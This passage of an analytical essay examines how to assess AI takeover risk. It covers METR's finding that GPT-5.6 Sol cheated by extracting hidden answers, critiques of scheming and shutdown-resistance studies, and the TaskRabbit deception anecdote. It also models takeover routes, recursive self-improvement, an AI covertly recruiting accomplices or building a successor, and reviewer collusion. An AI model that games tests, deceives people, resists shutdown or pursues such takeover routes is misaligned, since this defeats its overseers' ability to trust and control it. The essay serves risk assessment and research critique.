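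A model that loses track of a coding task after ten minutes is unlikely to carry out a plan lasting months. So a short time horizon on coding tasks is stronger evidence that a model can't plan than a long one is that it can.

In METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used its interim submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR didn't consider any of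 these figures a robust measurement.

The most relevant figure depends on what the analyst wants to know. An employer who wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. An AI attempting a takeover wouldn't have to follow the rules, so the usual method leaves out a skill that could help it. But the 270-hour figure doesn't measure takeover ability either, because most problems outside a test have no hidden answer to steal. METR judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It based this on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and the time horizon could contribute little.

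### Errors in both directions

A score can understate what AI can do if the model has poor tools or deliberately underperforms, both described earlier, or if only older models are tested. It can overstate what AI can do if testers give hints, if there are no defenders, or if the model memorised answers in training. Many Kaggle solutions are public, for example, although MLE-bench's creators could not show that this had raised scores. Developers may also train models to do well on a particular test. In the comments on *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, one of the site's developers concedes that companies already do this with commercially valuable benchmarks such as METR's.

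We can't assume that these errors cancel out, because nobody knows how large most of them are. Which kind matters more depends on how people use the result. A company that cites a low score as a reason to release a model needs to rule out that the test understated the model's ability, while a researcher who says that a model can already replicate itself needs to rule out that the test overstated it.

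The result of a propensity test can also depend on who decides what counts as misbehaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had different AI judges score the same set of model answers. The share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether borderline scores counted. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and taste, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were then classed as misaligned. A 6% rate in a model trained on harmful material may therefore have nothing to do with the material being harmful.

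Even a real fall in detected misbehaviour can be ambiguous. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried that they had learned to avoid detection. It says ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers don't normally get before a release.

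### The comparison with ape language

Researchers have misread suggestive behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with another chimpanzee, Nim. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right ones. Nim also seemed to sign more or less at random until somebody gave him what he wanted.

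Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in much of the scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

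Control conditions are particularly important for claims that models resist shutdown. Researchers have told models to finish some maths problems and also to let themselves be shut down, and some models avoided the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether models waver as much when given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If they do, the behaviour may have little to do with survival. Gupta and colleagues report that a later investigation of one shutdown experiment traced much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions and a drive to finish the task. Clearer instructions might prevent that kind of resistance, but they would be much less likely to work on a model with a lasting aim to stay switched on.

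One example is enough to show that a behaviour is possible if the behaviour is too complicated to have happened by accident, or if a company has claimed that its model never behaves that way. Defenders of this research can make that argument, but one example doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Summerfield and colleagues give the comparison of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating.

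They also argue that models may only be playing a part, as an actor can play a gangster without being one. This is a good reason not to infer a stable motive from one fictional scenario. The argument is less reassuring when agents have real tools, because an agent that plays an embezzler while connected to the freight company's bank account can move the money.

They accept that the analogy is imperfect because chimpanzees, unlike AI models, don't become much more capable every few months, so researchers who wait for every possible control may publish too late to be useful. They still think the field has favoured speed too heavily. Another objection is that the stakes are high enough to justify accepting weaker evidence. They answer that this invites groupthink and damages the field's credibility. Both sides have a point, because judging evidence is separate from deciding what to do about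 it. A regulator can admit that the evidence for scheming is weak and still require precautions, which is close to what Uuk and colleagues recommend.

### What a good link would need

A good link between a test and a subtask starts with a specific claim about the subtask. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome, who is acting, what they already have, which bottleneck the AI weakens, and what human and physical obstacles remain. For the freight agent, the claim might be that with an email account and $10,000, it can get a contractor to rent servers in their own name and hide this from their employer for three months, in at least one of every 50 attempts. That rate could be plenty if people who refuse just delete the email, but it would be far too low if the first person to refuse calls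 the police.

The test should include the hardest part of the subtask, which is probably keeping the contractor's loyalty once they have doubts. It also needs a control group of contractors who get the same offer without any persuasion, because some would rent a server for $10,000 whoever asked. Researchers should use current models with the best available tools, and repeat the test as models improve.

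Researchers also need evidence that success on a simpler test predicts success on a harder one. In a study that CSIS describes, non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a separate trial of laboratory work with 153 people, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a multistage task. A test of written protocols would therefore have been a poor guide to what people could do in a laboratory at the time, though the trial used models from mid-2025 and newer ones might help more.

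Persuasion researchers could run a similar check by ranking models on how much they change people's opinions. They could then rank the same models on how well they persuade volunteers, over several weeks, to break a study rule at the risk of losing part of their pay. If the rankings differed, opinion surveys would be a weak substitute for tests of recruitment.

Even the harder test would fall well short of a real takeover, because no responsible researcher would let an AI recruit real accomplices against their employers. Uuk and colleagues point out that high external validity may therefore be unattainable in tests of the most dangerous properties, regardless of what AI can do. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes monitoring real incidents to make up for unrealistic experiments. These incidents happen under real conditions, but they lack a control group, and researchers can study only the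 ones that somebody notices.

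## AI research ability as a route to the other capabilities

Tests of hacking, persuasion or self-replication measure skills that a model already has. A model that failed all of them could still be dangerous if it were good at AI research, because it might build another system that passed. If research ability can provide the other skills, a model could need very few of the capabilities required for takeover at the start.

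### The argument since 1965

The argument has four steps:

1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to build a better AI.
2. The better AI is also better at AI research, so improvement continues and may speed up.
3. The resulting systems are good at the other things a takeover requires, such as hacking, persuasion and making money.
4. They use those skills to gain power that people can't take back.

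The first two steps go back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Sienicki and Sienicki point out that Good was describing a feedback process in technological development. It could run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, without requiring any program to rewrite its own code.

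Later writers set stricter requirements for self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with developing the idea of recursive self-improvement in his writing on "seed AI" from 2001 onwards. In his sense, an AI has to increase its capacity to improve, and getting better at some other task doesn't count. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" of 2007 is stricter still, since it may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial.

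The argument matters for takeover because of its third step. Bostrom's AI, for example, uses its skill at improving AI to gain the other five superpowers. In TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving*, an AI likewise gains autonomy, resources and influence by repeatedly improving itself.

People now use "recursive self-improvement" for several different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training computers or other outside inputs. Either could happen without the other, because fully automated research could still slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find, and AI progress could sustain its own acceleration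 while people still did part of the work.

### Research ability in the worked tree

In the worked tree, takeover requires lasting goals and access (A, 0.5) and at least one of two routes. Route 1 combines resources (B, 0.6) with hacking (C, 0.5), and route 2 combines persuasion (D, 0.4) with institutional authority (E, 0.3). The chance that at least one route works is 0.384, and multiplying this by A gives a takeover probability of 0.192.

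Now add an event F: the AI is good enough at AI research to supply B, C and D. Give it an invented probability of 0.3, independent of the rest. If F happens, route 1 is certain to work. If it doesn't, the old figure applies. The probability of takeover becomes

0.5 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.384) = 0.284,

which is about half as much again. But it can't rise above 0.5 however good the AI becomes at research, because every path still needs A.

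The list of requirements is now shorter, because {A, F} is a minimal cut set with two events, while the others have three. It leaves out institutional authority only because route 1 doesn't need any. If route 2 were the only route, F would raise the probability of takeover from 0.06 to just 0.087, since the AI would still have to get people to grant it authority.

AI research ability also gives defenders more to do. Blocking hacking and persuasion is no longer enough, because a model that is bad at both could build a successor that is good at them.

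The figure of 0.284 is probably too high, because research uses a lot of computing power and an AI acting alone may need resources before it can do any. If F helps only once the AI has B, the probability falls to 0.232 and more than half of the increase disappears. This matters less for an AI like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which does its research on its company's computers with the company's permission.

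### When improvement feeds on itself

Whether improvement would speed up or peter out depends on how much progress each extra bit of research effort buys. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues report, S rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Let L be the amount of research labour. A standard model from growth economics then gives

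yearly gain in S = L^λ × S^(1 − β).

Here λ is how much extra labour helps, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find as S rises. The returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β. If research labour has been growing steadily for a long time, *r* is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of labour.

Suppose that AI systems take over all the research, and that the labour they supply grows in proportion to S, since better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same machines. Putting S in place of L and dividing by S gives

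growth rate of S = S^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, so that *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.8, *r* is 1.25. If the first doubling of S takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the third 9.1. With β = 1.2, *r* is 0.83 and the later doublings take 13.8 and 15.8 months. A small difference in β therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, even though the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

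The formula contains two feedback loops. In one, existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better software makes AI systems more capable, which then find more improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure each loop's strength by the percentage rise in the rate of discovery that follows a 1% rise in S. Progress accelerates by itself if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

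Historical evidence mostly concerns the first loop. In industries from farming to semiconductors, its strength is well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) as finding that it is also below 1 for software and AI algorithms without additional loops. These estimates don't rule out an acceleration, because AI systems that do research add the second loop. Its strength is the product of how much software improvements increase an AI's capability and how much a more capable AI speeds up research, so the loop has almost no effect if either is close to zero.

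### Whether computing power is the limit

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, so more and better researchers may not help much if they have to share the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu (2025) on this possible bottleneck. The dispute is about how far skill and computing power can replace each other. If they are complements, adding more of one helps little without more of the other. If they are substitutes, a very good researcher can learn from ten small experiments what others learn from a hundred large ones.

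If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments, an AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the project's speed. To speed the project up further, the AI would have to choose experiments so well that it needed fewer of them. It is hard to predict how good an AI could get at that, and past data may be a poor guide because nobody has had researchers far better than people.

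Algorithms have improved while companies kept buying more computers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power supplies, capital or slow economic growth may limit these purchases in future. People may also remain a bottleneck if AI systems can do only some parts of research, for instance because the systems lack "taste" in choosing problems.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress was sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. In their model, this happens if AI research becomes at least 15% more productive with each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive, compared with about 2.4 times for a 9% gain. They concluded that AI was probably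 not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. But the 9% estimate depends on reported gains among engineers, the model is very simple, and they found plenty of evidence that the gain per point was rising.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed measurements come from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main results. The table also includes Anthropic's own published figure for code.

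| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark growth | How fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Staff estimates | How much more productive employees think they are with the best internal model | About 12 times |
| Code output | How much code an average engineer ships per quarter, compared with 2021 to 2025 | 8 times |

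Only the first row measures progress in AI. Engineers who ship eight times as much code haven't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, and METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees gave those estimates with little effort in informal polls, and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do.

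Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the estimates of 12 and 1.9 could still both be about right. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

Part of AI progress comes from training on more computers, and that part hasn't sped up, so software has to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. If software normally supplies half of the progress, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding software improvements takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make up for experiments that haven't sped up. She then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because months of fast progress have used up the easier ideas.

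The match with the staff's 12 is weaker support than it looks, because different assumptions would have given Cotra a very different answer. If labour counted for a third of research and experiments for two thirds, her range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27. She says that a figure substantially above or below 10 is plausible.

METR's own figure is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave values between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on tasks that are harder to check.

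METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the cause. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the defence given by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the public still has to rely on METR's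 judgement for the most important claim, that AI is the main cause.

Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with that model in September. In the card for Haiku 5.5, the estimate was 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

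All these numbers describe people and AI systems working together, which is their biggest limitation as evidence about takeover. METR heard that most of the gain comes from AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. An AI that had escaped its developer would have to work without the company's researchers, so a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't show that such an AI could improve itself at all. An AI secretly working against the company from inside would still have those researchers' help.

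AI could also double the pace of research and keep it there without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### From research to everything else

Even if the loop runs, the AI still has to turn its improvement into skills that matter outside a data centre, and this could fail at several points.

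First, success in mathematics has to carry over to AI research. According to BetaKit, Christiano claims that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than people had seen in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning had a month like that. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. But it also attracts more attention and investment, because automating AI research is a major goal for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

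Better AI research then has to produce systems that are better at other things. An AI researcher could hope that a generally more capable system would be good at politics, or it could train a system for politics directly. Training requires some way to score each attempt. A computer can check whether an attack on a test network worked, so hacking is fairly easy to train. Scoring persuasion requires people or a good simulation of them, and a real political decision, such as whether a government gives an AI control of its ports, can't be repeated a thousand times for training.

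Developers could use simulations to fill some of this gap, but skills that work in a simulation may fail outside it, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. For example, the freight agent might practise on a million simulated port managers. If the simulated managers forgive late payments and real ones don't, the agent learns to pay late and loses its first real contract.

In his interview with Patel, Christiano says he thinks a superintelligence would overcome this gap even if it had been trained entirely inside a data centre, because he expects it to be good at learning from real experience. If he is right, the freight agent wouldn't need to start as an expert on port managers, as long as it could learn from its first few mistakes.

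Ordinary deployment could make this learning faster. A thousand copies of the freight agent could negotiate at the same time and share what they learned, while a person can conduct only one negotiation at a time. The practice wouldn't look suspicious, because the copies would be doing the job their owners had given them.

Learning to do forbidden things is riskier for the AI. Suppose each failed attempt to recruit an accomplice has a 10% chance of exposing it. An AI that needs 20 failures before it becomes good at recruiting has about a 12% chance of getting that far unnoticed. If it needs only three, the chance is about 73%. How quickly the AI learns therefore matters a great deal, and tests that report only a model's final score don't measure this.

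Cunningham and colleagues describe how transfer could fail. In their account, narrow capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, could improve very quickly while the broad capabilities that most valuable work requires improve slowly, because these depend less on efficient algorithms. The narrow capabilities might not even be enough to keep the loop running, if AI systems became excellent at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of research that progress requires. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that improving one component of an AI need not improve its general research ability.

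Patel also asks Christiano why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. The improvement may be concentrated in things that few customers pay for. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly businesses change their habits, and the models that accounted for much of METR's result were not on sale. Slowing revenue growth is therefore only weak evidence against transfer.

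Present-day models have uneven capabilities. On the Remote Labor Index, they did hours of coding in minutes but couldn't transcribe music. They already out-persuade elite debaters by text, so they may need little further improvement at that kind of persuasion. The evidence is less favourable for physical work, at least for models from mid-2025, which helped people much more with writing laboratory protocols than with doing the laboratory work.

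Transfer may therefore be strong for hacking, uneven for money and persuasion, and weakest for institutional authority. In the tree, if research ability made the AI a perfect hacker but did nothing for resources or persuasion, the probability of takeover would be 0.232. If it also raised resources and persuasion to 0.8 each, the probability would be 0.262, not far below the 0.284 for complete transfer. Transfer could therefore be imperfect and still be strong enough to matter.

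### Whether a successor would share the AI's goals

An AI that builds a smarter successor has the same problem as its own developers, which is getting a powerful system to pursue particular goals. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. An AI with no better methods than ours might face similar odds. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, puts off improving itself for this reason, while Agent-4 in *AI 2027* designs a successor that serves its goals.

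The AI might have some advantages over its developers. It could start from a copy of itself and make small changes, checking after each one whether the new version still made the choices it would make itself. But if it had to hide the project from its overseers, it couldn't run large tests openly.

Suppose that in the worked tree a successor keeps the original AI's goals half the time, and that the original's plan fails otherwise. The chance that an AI takes over *for the original's goals* then falls from 0.284 to 0.209. An AI that has A but builds no successor has a 0.384 chance of success by the ordinary routes, so it would do better to build a successor only if it thought the chance of passing on its goals was above 38.4%.

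This may deter a careful AI, but it gives people little protection once a successor exists. A successor with different goals could still take over, and people would have no reason to prefer its goals to the original's. Even an AI that didn't want a takeover, and was honestly doing the research its company assigned, could produce a misaligned successor by mistake, much as human developers might.

People could check the successor before using it, but Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so that they have to rely on AI systems to review each other. If the reviewers had helped to plant the unintended goal, they might not report it.

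### How safety policies treat research ability

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for AI research described a skill, while Google DeepMind's described an effect in the world. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes both kinds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the two ways to meet its threshold:

- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
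- Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. It must be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of this, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

The second route doesn't require an AI that can work alone, and Anthropic has now taken it. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this.

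On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

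Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. A company that waited for two clear years of data might finish building the dangerous system first. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, so outsiders can't assess the forecast.

Under its policy for this threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and regular alignment assessments. It lists stronger measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

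These plans mostly address A, by making it harder for an AI to keep an unintended goal or hidden access. The threshold measures a company's pace, so it could miss an AI that had copied itself elsewhere and was doing research there, since that work wouldn't speed up Anthropic. It also doesn't show whether gains in research carry over to persuasion or politics.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. He also delayed the start of the next model's main training from November to January. Amodei said AI systems can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to in the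 near future.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait before each new model can work on its successor hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic needs six more generations of models once full self-improvement begins, he calculates, the waits would add up to 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's own recommendation. Two weeks isn't trivial next to the current gap between models, since Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. But the previous model can keep working on the successor during the wait, so the rule delays only the newest model's contribution.

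## Physical and institutional obstacles at each step

Most decompositions focus on what the AI can do. Some sceptics instead ask how the world would respond to each step, and whether physical limits, slow institutions or human opposition would stop the AI. For example, an AI that became superb at hacking and persuasion would still need somebody to run the power station that supplies its data centre.

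### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The fullest study of this kind is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which one good counterexample could refute. They defined extinction as the death of every human, and examined whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

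RAND researchers examined three threats that people often call existential. The table combines Vermeer's account with the report passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Case | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to kill everyone | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
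| Pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them | Impossible to rule out |
| Geoengineering (deliberately heating the planet) | The AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide its purpose | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or an AI might gain unauthorised control if safeguards became weak. RAND's verdict would hold even if one of these happened, because some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter even if every warhead exploded.

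To cause extinction, an attacker using a pandemic would also have to leave too few survivors for the species to recover. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The survivors would be the people who were hardest to reach, so killing them would be a different task from causing the pandemic.

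Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the Earth uninhabitable. Industry could produce that much, since it makes a greater weight of plastic each year. The obstacle is that international monitors would have to fail to detect the gases.

The three cases might also be easier to carry out together than they look separately. The Sociable quotes the report's warning that a capable attacker might combine methods, so no single method would have to reach everyone. Survivors of one disaster would be less able to survive the next.

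RAND concluded that in any of these cases an AI would need all four of the following: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Only persuasion and deception appear on all three published capability lists compared earlier. Vermeer thinks somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, although he opposes halting AI development as a precaution. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. These measures would make it harder for any attacker, human or AI, to cause extinction.

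### Control without extinction

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. The objection is fair, because failing to find a route to extinction through those three methods is little evidence that a fourth would fail, though analysts can only assess methods that someone has named.

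The Observatory's stronger objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. RAND's nuclear scenario fails because some people survive, but an AI that could frighten or persuade people into obeying would rule those survivors.

The comparison leaves out much of what made the surrender possible. The Netherlands faced an army that could occupy it, and the occupation ended five years later because other countries kept fighting. An AI would need a lasting way to enforce its orders and would have to withstand opposition from everyone it hadn't yet subdued. Even so, the example shows that RAND's calculations about survivors are almost no use for estimating the chance of a takeover.

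They may also give less reassurance about extinction than they seem to. RAND's attacker has to kill people who are hiding, resisting and watching for it, but an AI that already held power could disarm people first and would have no deadline. One reader of the reply defends RAND for keeping to a narrow question, which is reasonable as long as nobody uses the answer to settle a broader one.

### How long an AI could last without people

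Needing human maintainers would constrain an AI even if nobody opposed it. In RAND's pandemic scenario, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

The electricity supply would probably fail first, because power stations need fuel, repairs and operators. A data centre's backup generators usually have only days of fuel. Cooling systems also need power, and their pumps wear out.

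The computers themselves could last much longer. Suppose that an AI has a million servers, that a fifth of those remaining fail each year, and that it can manage with 10,000. If the power stayed on, it would have enough servers for about 20 years. A smaller site with its own solar panels and batteries might therefore keep an AI running for years after the grid had failed, until a part broke that only a person could replace.

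Chip manufacture would be the last obstacle an AI faced, since it could stockpile chips, but it would be among the hardest to overcome. A chip factory needs very pure materials, specialised tools and a steady supply of spare parts from many other companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. An AI would have to replace the workers in this whole supply network, including miners and lorry drivers.

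An AI that left people alive and the economy working would not face these obstacles. Technicians would repair its servers for pay, much as Karnofsky's AI copies hire human allies, and they wouldn't need to know who their real employer was. In the freight story, the ports depend on the agent's schedules, but the agent also depends on electricians, which gives people some bargaining power. They could use it only if enough of them agreed to stop work and accept the resulting shortages.

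Robots could eventually end the dependence. If an AI needed 100 million robots, started with one million and doubled the number every year, it would have enough in just under seven years. Doubling every six months would halve the time. The doubling would continue only if the robots could also supply their own materials, chips and power, so the slowest of these supplies to grow would limit how fast the robots could multiply.

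In *AI 2027*, the AI turns on people only once robots have replaced them. The scenario accepts RAND's requirement and disagrees mainly about how soon an AI could meet it. The Observatory also suspects that robots capable enough for RAND's pandemic scenario may arrive soon.

### From knowledge to practice

An AI may know how to do a job and still depend on people to do the physical work. In the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, AI did not significantly change how many of the 153 novices completed the task.

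The trial could still have missed a real benefit from AI. If the novices were split into two equal groups and AI doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would detect the improvement only about 40% of the time. Because the trial used models from mid-2025, its result is better evidence that written knowledge can fail to become practical skill than of how much current models would help.

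Practitioners also think the practical difficulties of carrying out a biological attack are large. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and identified nine factors that make such attacks rare. She concluded that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may not greatly change this in the near term.

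Instead of recruiting novices, an AI could hire trained staff and give each of them a harmless-looking part of the work. This would make lack of skill less of a problem, but every extra helper might ask questions or talk to the police.

The philosopher David Thorstad looks for unsupported steps of this kind in his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks", which includes three posts about Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. He objects that even a toddler or a toad would benefit from more power, so an agent that would benefit from it won't necessarily try to disempower humanity.

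In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which at its peak employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how far the programme fell short, and cites an expert who concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

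This is useful evidence that having enough scientists and money doesn't make such a project easy. But the Soviet programme was meant to produce weapons that an army could use, not to cause a global catastrophe, so its failures are only indirect evidence about how hard it would be to cause one. An AI might also organise the work better or worse than the Soviet state did.

Thorstad also argues that the world can respond to pandemics. During the COVID-19 pandemic, measures such as distancing may have cut cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. He doubts that even 10,000 repeats of that pandemic would include an existential catastrophe. In the comments, Steven Byrnes replies that this is the wrong comparison, because 10,000 different natural pandemics would include some far deadlier than COVID-19. Another reader asks whether the few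 groups of experts Thorstad cites represent expert opinion.

Thorstad mostly argues that people who give high estimates haven't supported them. If he is right, readers should trust the 1 in 30 figure less, but they would still need separate evidence to conclude that the true risk is tiny.

### Whether new technology could remove the obstacles

In some takeover scenarios, the AI invents microscopic machines, so it doesn't need slow laboratories, hired workers or robot factories. Yudkowsky's version uses "diamondoid bacteria", machines made of diamond-like material. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, investigates whether this is realistic. He also questioned Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about experiments in mechanosynthesis, which means assembling structures by moving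 atoms or molecules into place.

titotal breaks the invention into questions that existing research can inform: how far work on the technique had progressed, what made it difficult, and how much machine learning might speed it up in the near term. Only then does he guess whether an advanced AI could develop it in a short time. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the version of his post on the forum LessWrong, he stresses that he examined one proposed method and never claimed to have debunked AI risk as a whole.

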